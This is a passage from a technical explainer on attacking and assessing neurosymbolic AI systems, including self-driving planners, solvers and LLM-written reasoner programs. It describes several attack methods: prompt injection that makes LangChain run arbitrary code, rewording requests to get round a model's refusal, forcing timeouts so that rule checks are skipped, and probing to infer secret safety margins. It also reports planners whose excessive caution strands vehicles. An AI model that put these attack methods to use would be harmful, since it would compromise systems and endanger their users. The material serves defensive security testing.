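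Test questions with known answers check the rules and the translation together. They need to cover the exceptions and the limits, such as a delay just under and just over five hours, because a wrong translation often gives the right answer in simple cases. AWS can generate tests in two ways, and both have a blind spot:

- A solver can produce scenarios from the formal rules, which a person then judges. If the rules have no variable for denied boarding, no scenario will mention it.
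- A newer feature, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced, writes questions and answers from the policy document. These can include the missing exception, but if a language model writes them, it may misread the document in the same way as the translator did.

Questions written by someone who knows the policy but hasn't seen the formal rules are therefore worth the extra effort. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced tools that help customers improve their rules with less manual work. If a tool uses the test questions to change the rules, the customer should hold some back for a final check.

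In software verification, a separate check can sometimes prevent translation errors from leading to false conclusions. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes a property of a program and explains why it holds, and another translates the explanation into logic. The translation sometimes omits a condition stated earlier. But Frama-C, a verification tool, then checks the proposed property against the program itself, so a bad translation can waste time but not get a false property accepted. This check is possible because the program is already written in a formal language. A refund policy exists only in ordinary language, so there is no formal original to check the translated rules against.

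## Testing the solver and planner under hostile inputs

Even a correct translation of the input can cause harm in the symbolic component. The formulas may take a solver hours to process, or an accurate list of nearby objects may make a planner stop unnecessarily. If a language model writes programs for the reasoner, those programs may read files or contact other computers. An assessor can test for these failures by treating the reasoner like any other software that receives untrusted data.

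### Why a small input can cause a large search

A solver for Boolean formulas works largely by trial and error, picking a value for one variable, deriving what follows and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. *SMTrap* (2026), which describes an overload attack on language models rather than on solvers, explains that modern solvers also learn a new constraint from each contradiction to avoid repeating the same mistake elsewhere in the search.

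Some short problems overwhelm solvers that reason by resolution, a form of logical inference. Suppose someone asks a scheduling system to put 11 meetings into 10 rooms at the same hour, one to a room. A person sees at once that this is impossible. The solver receives the request as 561 short constraints on 110 yes-or-no variables, and no constraint compares the number of meetings with the number of rooms. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of resolution steps needed to show that such a request is impossible grows exponentially with the number of rooms. A solver with built-in counting can settle the question quickly.

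Probabilistic reasoners face a further difficulty because they must add up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy the rules, rather than find just one. There are $2^n$ combinations of $n$ yes-or-no concepts. The driving task that Corallo and colleagues used has 21 concepts, so it has 2,097,152 combinations. Checking them all at one microsecond each takes about two seconds. With 40 concepts, it would take almost 13 days.

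Exact probabilistic inference is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every counting problem in the class #P. To see why, give every concept a probability of one half, independently of the others. Each combination then has the same probability, so

$$P(\text{rules hold}) = \frac{\text{number of combinations that satisfy the rules}}{2^n}$$

If we could calculate the left side quickly for any set of rules, we could multiply it by $2^n$ to count the solutions just as quickly, which nobody knows how to do in general. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes the reverse conversion, from a query to a weighted count of combinations.

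### Avoiding the full list

Hardness in general doesn't mean that a particular program is slow. Suppose a vehicle must stop if at least one of 21 hazards is present, and the hazards are independent. Listing the cases would mean adding up 2,097,151 probabilities, but the same result comes from

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{21}(1-p_i)$$

which takes 42 arithmetic operations. Compilation finds shortcuts of this kind and stores them as a circuit. The time needed to evaluate such a circuit grows only in proportion to its size, though for some rules the circuit itself is enormous.

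An attacker who can alter only the image usually can't overload a circuit that the designer compiled in advance, because the altered image changes the probabilities that enter the circuit but not the number of operations. The protection is weaker if each request needs its own circuit. DeepProbLog compiles a circuit for each query, so an input with more objects can require a larger one. A language model that writes a new formula for every question gives the attacker still more influence over the amount of computation.

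Scallop's limit on proofs also reduces computation. For example, five digits can add up to 22 in 6,000 ways, and with a limit of three, the program uses only the three most probable. But it then ignores the probability of the other 5,997.

Arithmetic also allows an exact shortcut. Ten digits have ten billion combinations but only 91 possible sums, so a program can add one digit at a time and store one probability per sum. *A Fast Convoluted Story* (2024) uses the structure of integer arithmetic to calculate exactly with 50-digit numbers, where every other system in its comparison timed out.

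### Measured slowdowns

*DPNL* (2026) compares several systems on adding two handwritten numbers. Its method has an exact mode and an "anytime" mode, which can stop early with an approximate answer. The table shows which systems finished within the time limit.

| Digits in each number | Combinations | DeepProbLog | Scallop, exact | DPNL, exact | DPNL, anytime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | yes | no | yes | yes |
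| 3 | 1 million | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 100 million | no | no | yes (6.1 s per example) | yes (0.27 s per example) |
| 8 | 10 quadrillion | no | no | no | yes |

The anytime mode stayed within one percentage point of the exact mode's accuracy wherever both finished. The older figures fit the same pattern. *A-NeSI* (2022) reports that DeepProbLog's time for a single input grew by a factor of 100 as the numbers got longer, as one would expect if each step adds a digit to both numbers.

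Other hybrid systems also spend much of their time on reasoning. Wan, Liu and colleagues profiled six of them in *REASON* (2026) and found that the symbolic and probabilistic parts took 34.8% to 63.9% of the running time. One, a text editor called Ctrl-G, took more than five minutes to complete a task on a desktop graphics processor. In *CogSys* (2025), enlarging a visual puzzle from a 2-by-2 to a 3-by-3 grid made a hybrid solver take about five times as long.

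Faster hardware provides limited help. Wan, Liu and colleagues' processor runs these workloads 12 to 50 times faster than the graphics processors they compared it with. If each added concept doubles the work, a 50-fold speed-up allows at most five more concepts in the same time.

These measurements used ordinary inputs, and an attacker would look for worse ones. Blurring an image might be enough to slow down some approximate methods. Suppose a reasoner checks combinations of digits from most to least probable and stops when it has covered 95% of the probability. If a network reads each of four digits with 99% confidence, the first combination covers 96%. If the digits are so unclear that every reading is equally likely, the reasoner has to check 9,500 of the 10,000 combinations.

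### Testing for overload

An attacker may find inputs that take much longer than average to process, so the assessor should look for the slowest case at each input size. The assessor can add objects to a scene, use images that leave the network unsure, and try formulas of equal length but different structure. The assessor should also record memory use and check whether one slow request delays other users.

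The first defence is to reject oversized problems before the solver starts. The second is a limit on time and memory, which must cover the whole request. If a system gives the solver 30 seconds per attempt and lets a language model repair its formula five times, one question can occupy the solver for three minutes.

A reasoner that runs out of time can sometimes still give a safe answer. Suppose it has found a probability of 0.55 for "stop" and 0.15 for "go", with 0.30 not yet examined. "Go" can reach at most 0.45, so "stop" must be more probable. If it had found only 0.40 for "stop", with 0.45 not yet examined, either answer could still prove more probable, and the system would need a fallback.

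### Planners that stop for harmless objects

A planner can finish on time, with accurate information, and still choose badly. The first systematic study of this weakness as a security problem was *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022), which tested the decision rules of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. The assumed attacker could only add ordinary objects to the surroundings, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another car.

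Their tool, PlanFuzz, first needs a definition of unnecessary caution. The researchers wrote rules for each driving situation based on common driving norms. For instance, a stationary object completely outside the lane should not stop a vehicle from following that lane. PlanFuzz then did the following:

1. It generated objects and moved any that broke these norms to the nearest acceptable position.
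2. It gave the planner the true size, type and position of each object, which excluded errors by the camera or detector.
3. It measured how close the planner's code came to an unwanted stop, and varied the most promising scenes further.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven could stop the vehicle permanently, one could prevent a necessary lane change and one could cause an emergency stop. On the scenes used for comparison, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

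One of Apollo's rules could cause a wrong decision even when perception was correct. The planner kept 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object, even one outside the lane. With objects at both edges of a 2.7-metre lane, it calculated that only 1.9 metres remained. The car was 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treated the empty lane as blocked and stopped. A better detector would not have prevented the stop.

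Autoware had a similar rule with a margin of 1.2 metres. In simulation, the vehicle was still waiting after about 30 minutes. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand past a cardboard box and a trash can beside a marked lane, then ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. It detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. The other eight came from cautious thresholds, which are hard to change because a smaller margin might cause a collision. The researchers suggest margins that depend on speed but did not test them.

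The problem persisted in Apollo 7.0. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests on that version and found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which they traced to 15 causes. The tests simulated ordinary traffic, without an attacker. In one case, Apollo placed an imaginary wall at a stop sign, as it normally does to make the vehicle halt. The planner then recalculated its route after the front of the car had crossed the line, so it no longer applied its stop-sign rules. Only those rules could remove the wall, so the car never moved again.

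The same planner could also brake too gently. In two cases it hit a stationary vehicle that it had detected about 20 metres ahead. Full braking needed only about 6.5 metres, but a step that smoothed the ride prevented it. An assessor who loosens a cautious rule should therefore repeat the tests for collisions as well as those for needless stops.

The basic test for over-caution is to give the planner correct object data, add harmless objects and check whether the vehicle still makes progress. The usual fallback is a limit on how long the vehicle may stand still before it tries another route or asks for help, and that limit needs testing too. Wan and colleagues found that bicycles parked beside a junction could defeat all of Apollo's timeouts there. Kim and colleagues found that Apollo's code had no provision for rerouting a car stuck behind a stationary vehicle near a junction, although its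 documentation described rerouting after a long wait.

### Generated programs and the interpreter's privileges

When a language model writes a program for a reasoner, the interpreter that runs the program becomes part of the attack surface. The damage a hostile program can do depends on what the interpreter is allowed to do. SMT-LIB, a standard language for sending formulas to solvers, is mainly a way to state a problem and request an answer. Many versions of Prolog, a language for logic programs, can also open files and start other programs. Some systems instead have the model write Python code that calls a solver. Even if the solver is harmless, the code around it can do anything Python can do on that computer.

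LangChain, a popular framework for connecting language models to other software, had a flaw of this kind in 2023. One component answered mathematical questions by running Python code written by a model. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the component run arbitrary code, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (CVE-2023-29374). The developers switched to a library for evaluating numerical formulas, but a second entry (CVE-2023-39631) describes arbitrary code execution through that library too. This component is a hybrid system only under Belle and Marcus's broad definition, but a logic interpreter with the same privileges would create the same risk.

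The assessor should test the interpreter directly, without the language model. A model's refusal to write a harmful program is not a reliable barrier, because rewording the request may get round it. The assessor needs only harmless probes, such as a program that tries to read a dummy file outside its own folder or contact a server the assessor controls, and both attempts should fail.

The safest arrangement is to accept only the few kinds of statement the task needs and to run them in an isolated process without network access, passwords or write access to the rules. Li and colleagues restrict what a translator may write to keep it from inserting conclusions, and this restriction would also remove most opportunities to run commands. If the isolated process blocks a program, the system should report a failure rather than run the program again with more privileges, which would defeat the purpose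 of the isolation.

### When the reasoner gives no answer

Overload, a blocked program and a crash all leave the rest of the system without a result from the rules. The designer has to decide on a fallback in advance, and an attacker who can cause one of these failures can also choose when the fallback takes effect.

| Fallback | What an attacker gains by forcing it | Main condition for safe use |
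|---|---|---|
| Stop or refuse | The service becomes unavailable | Stopping is safe at that moment |
| Hand over to a person | A queue builds up | Enough people are available and reachable |
| Answer without the reasoner | The rules no longer apply | A wrong answer does little harm |

**Stopping** suits a chatbot that can decline to answer, but it can be dangerous on a road. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in 2026 because of what police called a "system malfunction". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their vehicle had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Nobody was hurt, and the police did not explain the malfunction.

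The planner also handles safe stops, so if it fails, the vehicle may be unable to stop safely. In 157 of the 520 hazardous cases in Kim and colleagues' tests, the vehicle failed to complete an emergency stop or pull over. A vehicle needs a simpler way to stop that does not depend on the planner.

**Handing over to a person** works while requests are rare. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sometimes asked for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes a backlog to a sudden rise in these requests, which delayed responses and added to congestion. The cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that vehicles could lose contact with remote staff. According to Futurism's *Emergency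 Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, an official testified at a later city hearing that one of her staff had spent nearly an hour on hold with the company.

No attacker caused the backlog, but anyone who could trigger uncertainty in many vehicles at once might cause another. Suppose 20 people can each handle one request a minute and 60 requests arrive every minute. After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes half an hour to reach a person. An assessor should test the handover at the highest rate an attacker could cause, and with the connection cut.

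**Answering without the reasoner** keeps the service running, but it can turn overload into a way round the rules. Let $a$ be the share of requests on which an attack makes the network give the attacker's answer, $b$ the share of those answers that the rules allow, and $t$ the share of requests on which the attacker can force a timeout. If timeouts don't affect the network's answer and are equally likely for permitted and forbidden ones, the attack succeeds on

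$$a\,[(1-t)\,b + t]$$

of all requests. Suppose the attack fools the network 90% of the time and the rules forbid the resulting answer, so $b = 0$. Without timeouts, the attack never succeeds. If the attacker can force a timeout on half the requests, it succeeds on 45% of them, and if every request times out, on 90%. The attacker doesn't have to find a mistake in the rules or produce a false concept that satisfies them.

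DeepProbLog has no separate network answer to fall back on if its reasoner returns no answer. A designer who adds a learned output layer to supply one brings back the risk of impossible answers. Where the reasoner only checks an answer that a network has already produced, designers can more easily let unchecked answers through by accident, because the surrounding software may treat a missing verdict as approval.

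To test for this, the assessor should submit an input whose answer the rules reject, force a timeout and check that the system still blocks the answer. If the service must keep running when the full program fails, it can still enforce a small set of essential rules with a known maximum running time. For a vehicle, that set might contain only the rule that it must brake for a red light or a car in front.

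## Choosing a design that exposes less

A simple fallback with a known running time is easier to plan from the start than to add to a finished product. The same is true of most choices that determine what an attacker can reach, so a designer should weigh them before building anything. The first choice is whether the rules act only during training or also when the system is in use.

### Rules in training only or also in use

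If a system uses symbolic rules only during training, the deployed model has no reasoner for an attacker to overload and no interface between neural and symbolic parts to tamper with, but the rules can't block a bad answer.

*NeuroShield* (Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) uses this arrangement to help a network resist evasion attacks. The network sorts photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes. Extra output layers predict attributes such as shape, colour and category, and a table lists the attributes each class should have. A stop sign, for example, should be red and octagonal.

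The main rule penalty compares the network's confidence in a class with its confidence in that class's attributes. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$L = -\log \min\left(\frac{\prod_j p_j^{w_j}}{p_{\text{class}}},\ 1\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{class}}$ is the probability of the class, $p_j$ the probability of attribute $j$, and $w_j$ a weight that grows for attributes the network often gets wrong. If the network gives "stop sign" and each of three attributes a probability of 0.9, with all weights at 1, the penalty is 0.21. If the probability of "octagon" falls to 0.2, the penalty rises to 1.71.

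A second penalty encourages the network to spread its confidence over all classes with the same attributes, such as all speed limit signs. This makes its mistakes easier to interpret, but it does not stop an attacker from making the network read a speed limit of 30 as 80.

Sarvestani and colleagues trained the network on both clean and attacked images. They used two attacks, each of which could change a pixel's brightness by at most 8 of 255 steps. FGSM changes the image once, in the direction that most increases the error, and PGD does so repeatedly with smaller changes. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

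| Training images | Rules | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Clean | yes | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| FGSM | no | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Clean and FGSM | no | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
| Clean and FGSM | yes | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| PGD | no | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| Clean and PGD | no | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| Clean and PGD | yes | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |

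Rules alone made the network worse against PGD, the stronger attack. They helped only when the training set also contained attacked images. The paper's main reported gains are 18.1 percentage points against FGSM and 17.35 against PGD, both compared with networks trained on attacked images without the rules.

The second gain depends on a baseline that doesn't work. That network classified 4.5% of clean images correctly but 38.7% of attacked ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst permitted attack can't exceed 4.5%. Training on PGD images doesn't normally lower accuracy this much. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, similarly trained a network on 12 types of sign from the same collection. Their network reached 93.7% on clean images and 71.8% under an attack with what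 appears to be the same limit.

The networks trained on clean and FGSM images make a better comparison because both work on clean images. In that comparison, the rules added 16.4 points against FGSM and 8.6 against PGD. These gains are useful, but the PGD gain is about half the headline figure.

Sarvestani and colleagues describe no attack adapted to their defence and don't report how many steps PGD took. A stricter test would add steps and starting points until the accuracy stopped falling. The 56% accuracy is therefore an optimistic estimate, and even at face value, the attack succeeds 44% of the time. If a product also used the attribute outputs as a check, an attacker would have to change the class and its attributes together.

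Rules that also apply when the system is in use can correct the network's answer. Gürel and colleagues combined a sign classifier with detectors for shape and content, using weighted rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal". On images with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the rules raised accuracy from the plain classifier's 43.1% to 71.8%, but they lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.1 points. On stop signs altered by a published physical attack, accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5%. The stop-sign results come in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test used only about 40 images.

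This design adds the reasoner, the rule weights and every extra detector to the attack surface. In the tests where the attacker knew the model's internals, the attack targeted only the main classifier. The gains would probably shrink if the attacker also targeted the detectors.

### Fixed or updatable rules

Rules that nobody can change after release have no update channel for an attacker to misuse. But the manufacturer can't correct them, so a planner with an excessive safety margin would keep that margin permanently. Updatable rules add the update server, the signing keys and the people who approve changes to the attack surface. An update can also activate a backdoor that the old rules blocked. None of the experiments above compared the two options under attack, so the choice depends on who could realistically write to the rules file.

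One compromise is to fix a core set of prohibitions that updates can add to but never remove from. A vehicle could receive a new rule to brake for flooded roads, but no update could cancel the rule against running red lights. An attacker who took over the update channel could then cause needless stops but could not permit a dangerous action.

This works only if updates can't add exceptions or redefine symbols either. It also makes errors in the core expensive, because correcting one might mean recalling the vehicles. Stored facts change too often to be handled this way, so they need a record of where they came from instead.

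### Hard choices or probabilities

An interface that passes on only the network's top choice gives an attacker less to adjust, but a similar restriction made almost no difference when the Scallop models were attacked.

The drawback of passing only the most likely label is that the rules can't take the network's uncertainty into account. Suppose a detector gives "red light" a probability of 0.9. If the interface passes only the likelier of "red" and "not red", an attacker has to push the probability below 0.5 to hide the light. If it passes the probability itself and the vehicle brakes whenever that exceeds 0.05, the attacker has to push it to 0.05 or lower. The low threshold also makes false alarms easier to cause, because raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.06 is enough to stop the car on an open road.

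A designer who passes probabilities also has to choose how to combine them. Chen and Zhao compared their original design with the version that tolerates some wrong attributes, using the same trained network and circuit for both. In one task, the system had to add five digits while an attack disturbed its reading of one. With pixel changes of up to 0.11, the original's accuracy fell below 40%, while the tolerant version's stayed above 80%.

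They had restricted the data to combinations of digits that differ enough for the system to tolerate two errors, and few natural tasks have that much redundancy. On real traffic signs, where the system could tolerate one error, the two versions did about equally well. An attack on one attribute also affected others. Chen and Zhao suspect that the network had learned to infer one attribute from another, such as "white" from "diamond", because the two always occur together in that dataset. Training on attacked images reduced the effect.

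Tolerating too many wrong digits makes the system useless. When Chen and Zhao let it accept five wrong digits out of five, its output no longer depended on the image. Its accuracy was 29.9% both with and without the attack, so by their measure it was perfectly robust.

One design trains the network and the circuit separately, so no training signal passes through the rules. But it needs a label for every attribute, and an attacker could poison those labels.

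### One input source or several

A second detector on the same image adds weights and training data to protect without adding a new view of the street. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) gives an example in favor of extra detectors. If one network detects cats, another detects animals, and the system has a rule that cats are animals, an attacker who wants a false "cat" has to fool both networks.

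Gürel and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simplified case in which the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong under attack. With $n$ supporting detectors for each of two kinds of rule, the accuracy over clean and attacked images together is at least

$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha - \epsilon)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which a detector correctly gives the signal its rule depends on, and $\epsilon$ the rate at which it gives that signal wrongly. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the guarantee is 51% for one detector of each kind and 97% for five.

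The proof assumes that the detectors make independent errors. If one altered image fools all ten, they protect no better than one detector. Attackers can design images to do this, as *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed with attacks that evaded a learned check of scene context more than 80% of the time in most cases.

A different sensor is more likely to fail independently. In *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) compared a camera with a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, to detect attacks that falsify an object's position.

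The attacker can change the position, size and orientation of objects detected by the LiDAR but cannot change the camera image. The attack moves an object towards or away from the vehicle along the camera's line of sight. The moved object still covers almost the same area of the camera's view, so a check that compares outlines does not detect the change. The attack could move objects more than 40 metres while the overlap between outlines stayed above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

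Hallyburton and Pajic instead compare scene graphs, which record objects and the relations between them. They did this in three steps:

1. They gave the camera image to a general-purpose vision-language model and asked it to build a scene graph.
2. A standard detector found objects in the LiDAR data, and hand-written geometric rules derived relations such as "in front of" or "near".
3. Software matched the objects in the two graphs and looked for relations that differed.

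The paper presents one simulated scene in detail, with a nearby car, a van and a bicycle at medium distance, and a truck far away. The graphs matched until the attack moved the van away from the vehicle. They then differed on how the van and the truck were related, which exposed the change.

This is a feasibility study. The main text gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, and several parts of the design are only proposals:

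- checking each graph against general knowledge about physics and traffic
- checking that relations change plausibly over time
- allowing for noisy or incomplete graphs
- using the graphs to decide how far to trust each sensor
- replacing the vision-language model with a faster, specialised one

Noise may be the hardest of these problems. An exact comparison can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake by the vision-language model, so it might raise many false alarms in traffic.

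The attack kept the outlines aligned but wasn't designed to preserve the relations. Suppose the van is 20 metres away and the truck is 60 metres away. If an attacker moves the van to 50 metres, it is still in front of the truck, so the graphs might differ only in whether the van is "near" or "far". The check also adds components to protect, including the vision-language model, which might respond to misleading text on a roadside poster.

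### When a rule check adds protection

The comparison of scene graphs can help because the attacker doesn't control the camera. Most rule checks need such information, and they also have to forbid the output that does the harm. Let $u$ be everything the attacker can alter, $c$ the information the attacker can't alter, and $h$ a harmful output. A check with rules $\mathcal{K}$ protects against $h$ if

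$$\mathcal{K}(u, c) \models \neg h \quad \text{for every } u \text{ the attacker can produce}$$

The table applies this to four checks.

| Check | Uses information the attacker doesn't control | Forbids the harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Driving rules applied to an altered image | no | yes, if the detector reports the danger |
| Ban on "forward and stop" | not needed | no |
| Camera and LiDAR graphs, with only the LiDAR attacked | yes | only if the attack changes a relation |
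| Trusted message from a traffic light, with a rule to brake on red | yes | yes |

Rules don't need trusted information to block outputs that are harmful in every situation. For example, a rule can limit a warehouse robot to one metre per second without using camera data. But acceleration is dangerous only in some scenes, so the rules need a reliable description of the scene to forbid it at the right time.

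A plausibility check often fails to prevent harm. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) reports an attack that made a network mistake one of two people for a horse. The check accepted the result because people and horses often appear together. It also flagged a harmless photograph in which a real boat was out of place.

Corallo and colleagues' reachability measure shows how far a set of rules meets the second requirement for a trigger that always forces the same concept. The designer should calculate it for each output that would do real harm and ignore outputs that are merely contradictory.

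### One-way flow or feedback

In a one-way design, the network sends symbols to the reasoner and receives nothing back. This removes the repair loop and any error messages or training signal from the reasoner. The drawback is that a small formatting error ends the request, and language models often make such errors when they write formal statements.

No published study seems to compare the same system under attack with and without feedback. A reasonable compromise is to limit the feedback. The reasoner could return one of a few fixed error codes instead of free text, and the system could allow only two attempts. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for coding agents. In its design, a neural model suggests actions, and a symbolic layer enforces permissions and labels that control where information may go.

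Feedback to perception has a less obvious cost. Suppose a detector that treats red and no red as equally likely beforehand gives "red light" a probability of 0.6 after processing the image. A designer then lets a stored map adjust the detector's expectations. If an attacker edits the map so that it gives only a 10% chance of a red light at this junction, the same image now yields

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.14$$

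The detector's output now appears to confirm the false map. Keeping the two sources separate would have revealed a conflict, but the vehicle could not then use the map to interpret unclear camera images.

### Publishing rules and explanations

Publishing the rules lets both reviewers and attackers read them. Reviewers can find serious errors this way, such as the planning flaws in Apollo and Autoware, whose code is public.

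An attacker can study the same rules and choose a harmful output that the rules allow. The position paper *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes attacks that try to break a stated rule instead of just changing the answer. It argues that this greatly narrows the search as the number of concepts grows. The paper recommends the technique for strengthening and monitoring networks, so defenders would also benefit from testing against their own rules.

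Keeping the constraints secret helped to some extent in tests by Melacci and colleagues, who also showed how to build an attack that uses them. But an attacker may not need a copy of the constraints. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) uses methods from formal logic to learn constraints from data, and argues that a realistic assessment has to include them in the attack.

Answers to individual requests also reveal rules. If a planner keeps a secret margin between 0 and 2.56 metres, an attacker who can test whether it stops for an object can halve the range with each test and locate the margin to within a centimetre in eight tests. A published score helps the attacker even more, because it shows whether each small change to an image brought the output closer to the target.

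Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to keep rules that permit a harmful output. There is a strong case for showing the rules at least to outside reviewers, because reviewers can find errors that affect every user, and a determined attacker can often infer the rules anyway. A company that isn't ready to fix what reviewers find has more reason to delay full publication.

Operators should decide separately how much explanations reveal. A passenger who is refused a refund needs the rule and the facts behind the refusal to challenge it, but doesn't need the translation confidence to three decimal places. The operator can give users the rule and the facts of their case, limit repeated queries, and keep exact scores for auditors. The drawback is that outside researchers can't reproduce a decision without asking for access.

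### A redesigned driving system

The following redesign of the driving system from Manginas and colleagues is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. In the original, the rules only score an action that a network has chosen. In the redesign, the rules control the action, so the car may accelerate only while they permit it.

**An independent distance sensor.** The designer adds a radar and a rule that the car must brake if anything ahead is closer than its stopping distance. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that distance is

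$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 26.25\ \text{metres}$$

The rule uses 30 metres to leave a margin. If a stationary car is 20 metres ahead, the vehicle brakes even when an altered image lowers the value of "car in front" to 0.1.

The vehicle also still brakes if the camera alone reports a car. Suppose an attack fools the camera 90% of the time and the radar 10% of the time, independently. Hiding a car now requires fooling both sensors, so the attack's success rate falls from 90% to 9%. But creating a false obstacle requires fooling only one, so the success rate for that attack rises from 90% to 91%. The rule also treats every object as stationary, which would cause needless braking in dense traffic. A metal box beside the lane might also trigger the rule.

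**Signed rules.** The vehicle loads its rules, symbol definitions and stopping distances only if two engineers have signed them. An attacker who hacks the update server then can't change them without the signing keys. An attacker could still try to install an older signed version with a known fault, so the vehicle should refuse any version older than the one it has. Urgent corrections will take longer because two people have to approve them.

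With a **safe timeout**, permission to accelerate expires after 0.1 seconds unless the rules renew it. If it expires, a simple backup controller slows the car and pulls it over along the last path the rules approved, while the radar checks for obstacles. The car travels 1.5 metres before the timeout takes effect, but the half-second delay already includes this time. An attacker who overloads the main computer can no longer get an unchecked action through, but can still make the car pull over.

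| Change | What it closes | New component | Remaining attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Hiding a car by altering only the image | Radar, its software and its connection to the rules | Fool both sensors, or create a false obstacle |
| Signed rules | Unapproved changes to rules and definitions | Keys, signature check and version counter | Steal the keys or deceive the reviewers |
| Safe timeout | Accelerating without a verdict | Timer, backup controller and stored path | Force the car to pull over repeatedly |

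If each row's new components count as one entry point, the coarse total rises from seven to ten. An attacker at the roadside with only an altered image can no longer hide a car, but can still hide a red light. Radar doesn't measure colour, so on an empty road the attack from the earlier example still passes with a score of 0.867. To prevent this, the designer needs a second source for the colour of the light, such as an authenticated radio message, and a rule for junctions where no message arrives.
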